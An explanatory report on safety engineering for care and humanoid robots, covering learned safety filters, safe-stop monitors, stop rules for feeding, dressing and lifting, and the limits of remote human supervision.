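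In one test, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles. A policy cloned from deliberately poor demonstrations spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a good policy. It worked without a hand-written equation for how sweets slide in a bag, and no limit on distance or force would have achieved the same result. A later system, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user show the filter an image of a situation to avoid, without retraining it.

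In the same experiments, when the researchers replaced the Skittles with M&M's, which come in stiffer bags, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the varieties. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value can each be wrong. The world model also needed examples of failure, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and nobody can collect similar demonstrations of injuries, such as a fork hurting a person's mouth.

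*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the cameras record next and becomes more cautious when the predictions are poor. This might help with a stiffer bag, which would not move as predicted. It would not help if the encoder had discarded the important information, because neither the prediction nor the new observation would contain it. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines this problem and the conditions under which a guarantee about the latent state also holds for the physical robot.

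Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the effect of such a loss. In their simulation, a ball moves through a maze with a block that only the camera can detect. They built three filters and used conformal calibration to set each one to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| How the filter learned about danger | Dangerous actions accepted | Those caused by the block | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
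|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Danger labels added to the world model's training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on danger | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target or came very close, but the one built on the finished world model missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block. Its encoder had left the block out of the latent state, even though the block was plainly visible in the images. This failure didn't show in the overall figure because most of the dangers came from walls. A care robot's filter might miss a hand raised in front of the face in the same way.

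The separate encoder did much better, and with it the ball reached as many goals as with no filter. The ball still touched a wall in 6% of runs, more than with the other two filters but far less than the 37% without a filter. The 2% bound applies to the random actions in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the actions a planner chooses. It requires at least 49 recorded examples of dangerous actions, and a bound of 0.1% would require 999.

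### Using both kinds of filter

A care robot can use a learned filter without relying on it for safety. The learned filter acts first and may slow the arm, change its course or stop it. A simple filter acts last and applies fixed limits on force and speed to the result. TAIL-Safe and the Skittles filter both create new movements, which can be wrong, so a learned filter placed last could undo the simple filter's protection. The safety argument should rest only on the simple filter, partly because the law may treat a learned filter as a safety component if the maker relies on it.

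*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Simplex in which nobody has to verify the fallback controller in advance, because a program checks the commands while the system runs. The paper proves that groups of simulated F-16 aircraft would not collide, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on predicting where an aircraft will go. Engineers have good equations for that, but not for how a person with spasticity will move while taking a bite.

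Two filters can also conflict. If the user's head jerks towards a spoonful of hot soup, the force filter requires the spoon to retreat quickly, while the learned filter requires it to move slowly to avoid spilling the soup. No movement satisfies both, so the designer has to decide in advance which injury to risk.

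## When stopping is itself dangerous

Most of the safeguards described so far protect people by stopping the robot. This works for a feeding arm clamped to a table, as long as the arm isn't touching anyone. But a robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

The American company Agility Robotics recalls in *Built for the Real World* that an earlier version of its humanoid, Digit, had a safety controller outside its body and fell if communication with that controller failed. The Washington feeding arm's "all clear" rule suits a fixed arm but could topple a walking robot in the same way. Agility later put a safety computer on board and made Digit come to a controlled stop before losing power. It still kept every deployed Digit behind barriers when the robot's movement or balance could endanger staff.

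A fall can do serious harm. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, give the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If a rigid, uniform rod of that height *L* topples from upright, its top hits the floor at

√(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s.

The calculated speed is nearly nine times the 0.78 metres per second that the factory-robot formula allows for a 6 kg arm hitting a chest, although a real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly. Nathan Bivans, technology chief of a robot-safety company, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

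### The chance of a safe stop

A humanoid therefore needs a fallback controller that brings it to rest while the motors are still running. Whether this works depends on what the robot is doing when the stop begins. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, turn this into a quantity that a network can estimate. For a robot in state *x* (its position, posture and movement), they define

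*V*(*x*) is the probability that the fallback controller, starting from *x*, reaches a chosen resting pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint.

A state is safely stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen level α, such as 0.95.

The definition always refers to a particular fallback controller. A robot leaning over a table might be able to stop safely by kneeling but not by straightening up, so a better fallback can make more states stoppable without changing the task policy. In Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*, the robot came to rest standing with its arms at its sides, and operators could then attach it to a support harness and turn it off. A private flat has no harness, so a home robot would need a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting or lying down.

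### Learning where the boundary lies

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding it by experiment would mean letting an expensive machine fall many times. Sun and colleagues therefore used a simulator. They placed the simulated robot in a state from a recorded run, started the fallback controller, and labelled the state 1 if the stop succeeded and 0 if it failed.

A network trained on these labels can learn probabilities, although each label is only a 0 or a 1. For a label *y* and an estimate *V̂*, training minimises

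−[ *y* log *V̂* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *V̂*) ].

If 8 of 10 stops from very similar states succeed, the average of this penalty is lowest at *V̂* = 0.8.

Most states in a normal run are easy to classify, so labelling more of them teaches the network little. The team's method, PRISM, looks for the difficult ones:

1. It trains a first network on states spread evenly over three runs.
2. It tests the network on a fixed set of states with known outcomes and notes where the errors are largest.
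3. It adds three new runs, taking many states from the stretches where large errors are likely and few from the rest.
4. It simulates a stop from each new state, retrains the network and repeats from step 2.

A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot a little over four feet tall, had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and put it down.

| Test and sampling method | Runs used | States labelled | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
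|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM did almost as well as even sampling on the same 54 runs while labelling about 40% fewer states. Its larger advantage over the 30-run version comes partly from having more varied runs. On the real robot, PRISM recognised slightly more unstoppable states but wrongly flagged more stoppable ones. This result doesn't show that PRISM's network was better, because a stricter alarm threshold could have had the same effect and the test covered only five runs.

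### What the monitor can and cannot do yet

The real-robot figures also depend on simulation. The team recorded the physical G1's states and then simulated stops from them, so the 94.1% appears to measure agreement with simulated stops. If 350 of every 1,000 states were unstoppable, roughly the share in the training data, the monitor would catch 329 and miss 21. It would also wrongly flag 195 of the 650 stoppable states.

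In the simulated task, most failed stops were collisions. The fallback controller kept the robot's legs still and moved its arms to a resting pose without taking account of the surroundings, so the arms hit something on the way. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object and low while it was walking. Stopping may therefore be riskier in care, where the robot's hands are close to a person for most of the task.

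The monitor also recognised fewer of the unstoppable states when the simulated floor had more grip than usual, 74.7% compared with 88.8%. Sun and colleagues explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little as it brakes, but with too much grip it tips over. Care homes often have non-slip floors, so a maker would have to train the monitor on them.

Sun and colleagues propose starting the fallback as soon as *V̂*, the estimated chance of a safe stop, drops below α. This works if that chance declines gradually, because a robot that stops at 0.94 will usually stop safely. In their task, however, a stop from a given state nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The estimate could therefore drop from almost 1 to almost 0 in a single step, and the monitor would trigger a stop that was almost certain to fail. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the state the robot is about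 to enter. The team has not yet connected it to the robot's switching logic, and for now it is meant to warn a human operator.

Sun and colleagues also claim too much about certification. At its strictest setting, their monitor recognised 99.4% of unstoppable states in simulation but only 62% of stoppable ones. They argue that more than 99% satisfies SIL 2, a safety integrity level comparable to performance level d. IEC 61508, the standard that defines these levels, accepts a failure rate below 1 in 100 for SIL 2 only if the safety function is needed no more than once a year. For functions in frequent use, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot entered an unstoppable state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of these events, its failure rate would be about 6,000 times the limit.

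Prather and Keller question whether failures per hour are a suitable measure for balance, because a robot can fall with every part in working order if someone bumps into it or the floor is wet. They recommend also measuring how often a balancing robot succeeds under stated conditions, as engineers do for self-driving cars.

### Five levels of stopping, and an unfinished standard

For a fixed arm, a conventional safe state is to apply the brakes and turn off the power. The IEEE group warns that a humanoid with locked joints may still topple, and suggests classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, fault or loss of power:

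- **Level 0:** the power goes off at once.
- **Level 1:** brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- **Level 2:** the robot curls up to endanger a smaller area, whatever is around it.
- **Level 3:** the robot senses its surroundings and moves to a safe state. A sublevel, 3-1, requires enough reserve power to do this after the main supply fails.
- **Level 4:** the robot always moves in such a way that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

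A humanoid could meet level 4 while tidying a room, for instance by leaning away from anyone who comes near. It could hardly do so while carrying a person, because that person would fall with it. According to the report, helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots.

Agility's newest model, Digit 5, lowers itself when people come close. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit to avoid a collision, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees as someone comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall. Agility built Digit 5 to share a space with workers at a safe distance, but a care robot has to touch people.

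The first international safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. ISO listed it as a committee draft under review in June 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. According to the German standards body DIN, a project to adopt the document as a European standard began in January 2026.

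The standard will not cover care, because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots used elsewhere, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO 13482 requires personal care robots to be stable, but the IEEE group points out that it relies on wheelchair tests and does not address robots that balance themselves.

### The same four responses in three care tasks

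A robot with a stable base may also be unable to stop safely if it is touching a person. It has four obvious ways to respond to an alarm: cut the power, hold its position, go limp or back away. "Going limp" here means the motors carry the arm's own weight but yield to any push.

A limited search in December 2026 found no experiment comparing these responses during feeding, dressing or lifting. The comparison below and the stop rules drawn from it are therefore based on analysis, not test results.

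| Situation | Cut the power | Hold position | Go limp | Back away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the mouth | The fork sags or locks in place | Dangerous if the head moves | The fork yields but stays in the mouth | Usually best, unless the teeth are closed on the fork |
| Arm half in a sleeve | The robot's arm may hang from the sleeve | The sleeve stays taut | The pull drops | Can tighten the sleeve |
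| Person lifted off a bed | The person falls unless brakes hold | Safe for a short time on a stable base | The person falls | The person loses support |

### A fork in the mouth

Suppose the robot holds the fork still while the user coughs, and their head moves 2 cm against it. To keep the force below the 4 N used as a limit in earlier examples, the arm must push back with no more than

4 N / 20 mm = 0.2 N per millimetre.

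An arm holding a position is usually much stiffer than this. Letting the arm go limp avoids the problem, but it leaves the fork in the mouth of a user who cannot move their head.

The robot therefore has to take the fork out, as the PR2 did with its spoon after an alarm. The exception is a user who has bitten down, because pulling would then load the teeth. A suitable stop rule has three steps:

1. Stop moving inward and let the fork yield.
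2. Withdraw slowly along the line of entry. If the pull exceeds a small limit, pause and yield until the user lets go.
3. Cut the power only once the fork is clear of the face.

The PR2 robot put the tip of the spoon 4 cm into the mouth. Withdrawing it at 2 cm per second takes two seconds, so the arm needs enough reserve power to move for at least that long, and longer if the user has bitten down. A maker could also attach the utensil with a coupling that releases under a light pull, which would work even if the electronics failed.

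An emergency stop button should start the robot's withdrawal and cut the power afterwards, because cutting the power immediately would prevent the robot from moving away. A separate controller has to carry out the withdrawal, since the learned policy may be the reason someone pressed the button.

### An arm half in a sleeve

Stopping a dressing robot can be dangerous when the sleeve is taut. If the power fails and 3 kg of the robot's weight hangs from the cloth, the pull is about 29 N, well above the 18 N at which the Carnegie Mellon dressing robot ended a trial. If the robot holds its position, a person having a spasm would pull against a fixed point. Moving the gripper back towards the hand may help, but moving it away from the body would tighten the cloth.

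Yielding is the best of the four responses, and in the British dressing experiment it let the user free the cloth. But users who can't free themselves remain attached to the robot. It can release them by opening its gripper, which gives this stop rule:

1. When the force limit is exceeded, stop pulling and yield.
2. If the sleeve stays tight or the user asks to be released, open the gripper.
3. Move the arm away only after the cloth has left the gripper.

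*Fuzzy Logic-Based Risk Assessment of a Parallel Robot* includes a related requirement for a machine that exercises the elbow and wrist. Its hazard list includes a power failure that leads to the patient's arm being crushed, and sudden spasms, during which the arm should still be easy to remove. A dressing gripper that opens when it loses power would meet the same need.

That gripper would be dangerous in other tasks, because it would drop a cup of hot tea in a power cut. A robot that both dresses people and brings drinks therefore needs a different response for each task and a reliable way to tell which task it is doing. The G1's resting pose would also be wrong for dressing, because lowering its arms to its sides while holding a sleeve would drag the person's arm down.

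### A person lifted off a bed

Lifting people can injure caregivers, which is a good reason to want robots that do it. *Participatory Action Design and Engineering of Powered Personal Transfer System* cites research attributing 43% of caregivers' musculoskeletal injuries to helping with transfers, and notes that the strain on the back can exceed safe limits even with mechanical aids. RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) describes the Robear prototype, whose tasks included lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. A later overview in *Motion Analysis and Tactile-Based Impedance Control of the Chest Holder* describes two-armed robots of this kind as expensive and complicated to operate.

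The December search found no published account of what a lifting robot does with the person it is holding when the power fails or someone presses the stop button. It also found no reports of lifting robots injuring anyone, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because hardly any have left the laboratory. A video mentioned in the Carnegie Mellon article shows a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child, who was not seriously hurt.

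Going limp or backing away helps in the other two tasks, but here either would drop the person. A person dropped from half a metre would land at about 3 metres per second. Brakes can hold the person for a while if the robot has a wide, stable base, but they cannot keep a two-legged robot from toppling. Nobody should be left hanging in a robot's arms for long, especially someone who is frightened or has fragile skin.

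The stop rule is therefore to lower the person onto the nearest surface that can support them, such as the bed or the wheelchair seat. Lowering someone half a metre at 10 cm per second takes five seconds, so the robot needs reserve power for at least that long, as at the IEEE group's level 3-1. If the motors fail, the brakes should hold until a caregiver can lower the person by hand. Many powered patient hoists already have a manual control for this.

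Between the bed and the chair, lowering the person would put them on the floor. If the gap is 60 cm wide and the robot moves at 20 cm per second, then for three seconds it has no good place to stop. The safest emergency response there is usually to keep moving, either on to the chair or back to the bed, whichever is quicker, and then lower the person.

The person may also resist being moved. In interviews reported in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, a nurse feared that a robot moving a patient with tense muscles could break bones. A lifting robot should therefore stop the movement that the person is resisting but keep supporting their weight, and then lower them slowly. The person also needs a stop button that triggers this sequence rather than simply releasing the motors. Older hospital patients felt safe with the leg-moving robot in *Use of robot technology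 in passive mobilization*, but the study listed the lack of an emergency stop button for patients as a shortcoming.

### Checking the way out before going in

In all three tasks, the robot has to prepare for a stop before the alarm comes. It should not enter a state from which it cannot stop safely. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, a controller outside the learned policy would allow a movement only if the state *x*′ that follows it satisfies

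*V*(*x*′) ≥ α.

SARA shield applies a similar rule to robot arms. Care robots need a different definition of failure. A feeding robot's stop fails if the force in the mouth exceeds a limit, even if the arm comes to rest correctly, and a lifting robot's stop fails if the person loses support.

A robot can do much of its checking just before contact. A feeding robot could wait in front of the lips until it has confirmed that the force sensor works, the reserve battery is charged and the path out is clear. A dressing robot could test its gripper by opening and closing it before taking hold of the sleeve. These checks need no neural network, and a failed check only delays the user.

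A learned monitor could add conditions that are harder to write down, such as an awkward posture. But if it wrongly rejected 30% of safe states, as the G1's monitor did, it would often keep the robot from feeding someone when nothing was wrong.

A maker would also have to show that the stop works. For feeding, it could start stops at random moments while the robot feeds a dummy head with force sensors. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such stops succeed, it would need *n* tests without a single failure, where

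0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299.

The result would apply only to the conditions tested. For example, tests on a dummy that never bites would not show what happens when the robot withdraws a fork from closed teeth.

Lifting cannot fully satisfy the rule while there is a gap between the bed and the wheelchair. The cheapest remedy is to push the wheelchair against the bed, lock its wheels and have the robot check both before it lifts. If some gap remains, the robot needs duplicate motors, brakes and power supplies so that no single fault can leave the person hanging over the floor.

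## Human supervision: the user, the caregiver and the remote operator

Most of the safeguards so far rely on a person at some point. Someone has to press the emergency stop, free a snagged sleeve, or lower a patient by hand when a lifting robot's motors fail. In a home, that person could be the user, a caregiver (a relative or paid aide) or a remote operator who watches through the robot's cameras. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify which of the three should provide it.

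### What each supervisor can notice

| | User | Caregiver in the home | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can notice | Pain, pressure, fear, too large a bite | The user's face and posture, and the whole arm from outside | Whatever the cameras and microphones pick up |
| Likely to miss | Anything out of view | Pain that the user does not show | Force, heat, anything out of the picture |
| Fastest stop | A fraction of a second, with a working control in reach | About a second, if watching and beside the robot | Over a second if already watching, much longer if called |
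| If asleep | No protection | Has to wake up and walk over | No protection until a colleague steps in |
| If confused | May allow a harmful movement or stop a harmless one | May press the wrong control | May misjudge an unfamiliar room |
| If unable to speak | Needs a switch, gaze or gesture control | Can still act by hand | Can still stop the robot but cannot question the user |
| If busy | May be chewing or working | May be cooking or out of the house | May be helping another robot |

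The user has the best information but is often the least able to act on it. For example, only the person being fed can feel a fork against the palate. VoiceGuard's arm halted about a fifth of a second after a spoken command, but few people can speak clearly with a spoon in their mouth.

Sometimes neither the user nor the caregiver can stop the robot in time. The user may choke silently while the caregiver is cooking next door, or both may be asleep at night. A robot should therefore confirm before each contact that a supervisor is ready, for example by waiting for a button press before every bite.

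Technicians who work close to a moving industrial robot often hold an enabling switch. The arm stops if they release the switch or clench it in fright. Stopping on a clench would also help a user whose hand spasms. But the switch requires a working hand, and holding it through a whole meal would be tiring, so in care it may suit the caregiver better.

### How far the arm moves before a remote operator can stop it

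Suppose a remote operator is watching a feeding arm that moves at 0.1 metres per second. The picture and the stop command together spend 0.2 seconds on the network, and the operator takes one second to react. The arm travels

0.1 m/s × (0.2 s + 1.0 s) = 0.12 m,

or 12 cm, before it even begins to brake. If the operator notices the mistake when the fork is 10 cm from an eye, the command arrives too late.

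One second is also optimistic. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) measured an average of about two seconds between a robot's mistake and the operator's takeover. With the same network delay, the arm would travel 22 cm. An operator could not react in time to a faster robot. The product page for 1X's home humanoid, NEO, lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second and no reduced limit for work near people. At that speed, a hand covers 70 cm in less than a tenth of a second.

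These figures are for an operator who is already watching. If the robot has to call someone first, that person also needs time to answer and work out what is going on. A remote operator therefore cannot protect anyone from a sudden dangerous movement. The robot's own force and speed limits have to do that, and the operator can help once the robot has reached a safe state. If the connection drops, the operator's stop command will not arrive, so the robot also has to be able to reach that state by itself.

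### ThriftyDAgger: calling a person when success looks unlikely

Researchers first used takeovers to improve behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot out of trouble, and researchers add the correction to the training demonstrations so that the policy learns how to recover. In human-gated methods, the person watches the robot and decides when to step in, while in robot-gated methods a program decides and calls the person.

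*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presented a robot-gated method with two triggers. The first is novelty, which they measured by training several copies of the policy on different random samples of the demonstrations and comparing the actions the copies propose. The copies tend to agree unless the situation is unfamiliar.

The second trigger is risk. A network *Q* estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later success counting for slightly less, and

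risk(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

This trigger is meant for familiar but delicate moments. One of the paper's examples is moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth, which leaves little room for error even if the robot has practised it many times.

The program calls a person if either number exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when the person's actions are close to what the policy would have done and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds keeps control from constantly switching back and forth.

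If the supervisor is willing to be called in 1% of time steps, each trigger's threshold is set at the value that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. In a simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, the novelty trigger then fired in 1.15% of steps and the risk trigger in 0.79%. The trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs alone and in 20 of 20 with human help, though people made about a fifth of the movements in the helped runs. A policy that failed 10% of the time even with help would still have about a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. On a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, the trained policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and 15 of 15 with help.

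In a separate study, ten people aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. They watched all three robots throughout with the human-gated method, instead of playing the game. The table gives averages for 350-step sessions.

| Method | What prompts a takeover | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
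|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's own judgement | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Expected disagreement between person and policy | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | The same, with longer takeovers | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who only watched the robots completed fewer tasks than people who played cards until ThriftyDAgger alerted them. The watchers also reported more frustration and mental effort, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of following several robots at once.

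The number of takeovers matters because each one interrupts something. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is the number of takeovers, *L* the steps lost in switching and *I* the steps the person steers each time. If switching costs ten steps, an assumed figure, the burden comes to about 258 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 455 for SafeDAgger.

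The study is good evidence that well-timed calls for help work better than constant watching for this kind of work, but it is weak evidence for care because the participants were young, the robots were simulated and a robot waiting for help could not hurt anyone. With ThriftyDAgger, each robot was idle for an average of 26 of the 350 steps.

ThriftyDAgger's triggers also estimate the wrong thing for a care robot. Suppose a policy always delivers the food but presses the fork into the palate. Neither trigger would call anyone, because the chance of success is high, which puts the estimated risk close to zero, and after enough such bites the situation is no longer novel. The same mathematics could instead estimate the chance of exceeding a force limit, but the network would need examples of excessive force, which researchers could collect on a dummy.

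The budget is also a problem because it depends on when people are available, not on how much danger the user is in. Hoque and colleagues suggest that it could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are on duty. That makes sense in a warehouse, but a person who needs turning in bed is in no less danger at 3 a.m. than at noon. A robot with too few supervisors should do fewer tasks rather than call them less often.

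### Learning from takeovers: Sirius and later systems

Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas built Sirius, a human-gated system in which an operator watches one robot continuously. The robot keeps working while a computer retrains its policy on the recordings. Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes: the original demonstrations, the robot's normal actions, the person's corrections, and the 15 robot actions before each correction, which match the two-second reaction time. Each class *c* has the weight

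*w*(*c*) = desired share of *c* in training / actual share of *c* in the recordings.

The target share for corrections is one half, so if they make up 5% of the recordings, each one counts ten times. The actions just before a correction get a weight of zero, because the operator evidently disliked them.

With the operator's help, the robot completed every run. After three rounds of retraining, the policy alone did better than policies trained with earlier methods, and it needed less help. But each task had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

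In this scheme, the robot's behaviour counts as approved unless the operator intervenes. If a caregiver looks away for two seconds while the robot presses a spoon too hard, the training data record the pressing as normal behaviour. Even an attentive operator's takeover is ambiguous, because the recording does not show whether it prevented a spill or an injury. A care robot would need at least two buttons, one for "this isn't working" and one for "this hurts".

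Later systems try to free the operator from constant watching. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* adds a network that predicts the results of coming actions and a classifier that flags likely failures. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a failure detector that calls in an operator when needed, so that one person can share control of several robots. Its robots needed more help than Sirius at first, but their intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of testing, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

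Newer projects pool experience from fleets of robots. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots learned from their own attempts and from human takeovers, and a single policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots and uses no human corrections. Its policy learns from recorded attempts and their outcomes, with task success as the objective. Omitting corrections saves a great deal of human work, but they were the only way a person's alarm could have reached the training data.

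Researchers in this field usually treat a falling rate of intervention as a sign of progress, but in care it could also mean that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. Gao and colleagues write in their survey that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

### One operator and ten robots

Remote supervision saves labour only if one operator can look after several homes. Suppose an operator has ten robots, each of which calls three times an hour for one minute. The operator is busy for

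10 × 3 × 1 min = 30 minutes in every hour.

If the calls come at random times, about half of them arrive while the operator is already helping another robot, so about half must wait. Queueing theory also gives the average wait. When each call takes *S* minutes and the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the time,

average wait = *ρS* / (2(1 − *ρ*)).

| Robots per operator | Operator busy, and calls that must wait | Average wait over all calls |
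|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 90 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With ten robots, queued calls wait a minute on average. If the operator has to finish the current call first, even an urgent call moved to the front of the queue would wait about 30 seconds, which is far too long for someone with a fork stuck between their teeth.

Calls from care robots would also cluster at mealtimes, because people eat at similar hours. If each robot called six times an hour over lunch, the operator would have no free time. The failure detectors described earlier could trigger calls even more often. At FIPER's rate of ten or eleven false alarms in a 30-bite meal, ten people eating in the same hour would generate about 105 minutes of calls.

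### Robbie, a robot in an ailing couple's home

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, shows how differently supervision can work in practice. O'Brien visited Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, also 59, uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after him. Their robot, Robbie, is a Stretch 4, which has wheels and a telescoping arm and costs nearly $30,000. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the project with funding from the National Institute on Aging.

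Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room and asks Brian a yes-or-no question, such as whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, the robot plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash once he has entered the bathroom. The couple keep the programmed care protocol on their wall. Because it is a set schedule with sensor triggers, Brenda can read what the robot is supposed to do, which she could not do with a learned policy.

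The Stretch 4 can also fetch a bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. O'Brien does not report Robbie doing this for Brian, and in the photograph of a Stretch bringing someone a drink, an engineer is operating the robot at the university.

O'Brien describes Robbie as "piloted" by the laboratory, which could mean that the laboratory is trying it out or that someone there can steer it. O'Brien does not say who can take over, whether anyone watches live, or what the system stores, but does report that the robot uses its cameras, other onboard sensors and sensors around the home to work out where it is and who is in the room.

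The robot has clearly helped the couple. Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long, but now she can go shopping herself. She also told O'Brien that she could go to a mahjong game because "Robbie's gonna take care of him". Her confidence may be justified for reminders. But if Brian fell during his workout while she was out, someone would need to notice and come, and the story describes no alarm that would call anyone.

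### NEO, a humanoid with remote operators

NEO, a humanoid for housework from the Californian company 1X, is not sold as a care robot, but its supervision arrangements are the most developed of any home humanoid so far. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which also produces training data. According to the product page, owners can also steer the robot themselves from anywhere through an app and a virtual-reality headset.

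Independent reports suggest that NEO depends on people more than the company's phrase "autonomously by default" implies. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot did nothing autonomously when it was demonstrated to the Wall Street Journal. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites a WIRED report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands. In October 2026, the Russian magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as on sale but working under an operator in a headset. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reports that the company planned its first deliveries to private American customers by the end of the year.

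Remote operators have little sense of touch. Road to VR points out that an ordinary headset and controllers do not convey whether a surface is soft or hard. NEO's new fingers can measure pressure and slipping, but the operator would need to receive those measurements in a usable form. Without them, an operator using the robot to dress someone could not feel the person's arm stiffen.

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the operator sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones during a remote session. Owners get some control over this through an app for setting the hours in which operators may take over, a promise to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear on video, and "no-go zones" that the robot may not enter under remote control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X also uses data from the robot's tasks for training.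 TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as promising not to sell the data or build profiles from it, and to let customers opt out. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, described the bargain more bluntly to the Wall Street Journal, saying that if you buy NEO in 2026, it is because "you're okay with that social contract".

These settings are reasonable for laundry but awkward for care. Ynetnews gives bedrooms and bathrooms as examples of no-go zones, but those are the rooms where people most need help with dressing, washing and getting up. An operator who may connect only between two and four in the afternoon cannot help with a fall at six. Blurring a person's face also prevents the operator from seeing a grimace and knowing to stop.

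An opinion piece in The Robot Report nevertheless recommends that 1X rely more on remote operation, with workers controlling humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. An experienced aide could then help people in several towns in one day. But steering a robot takes the operator's full attention, so each operator could handle only one robot at a time, and the calculation for ten robots would no longer apply.

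### Inattention and over-trust

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A care robot that goes wrong once a week would be much harder to watch, and its supervisor has less reason to look as it becomes more reliable.

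The most instructive accident happened in March 2018, when a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver was looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before it. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking while its own software was driving, expecting the driver to step in. The Georgia Tech feeding team similarly turned down the sensitivity of its anomaly detector because an experimenter was present. In the home, neither human supervision nor automatic protection should be weakened because the other is present.

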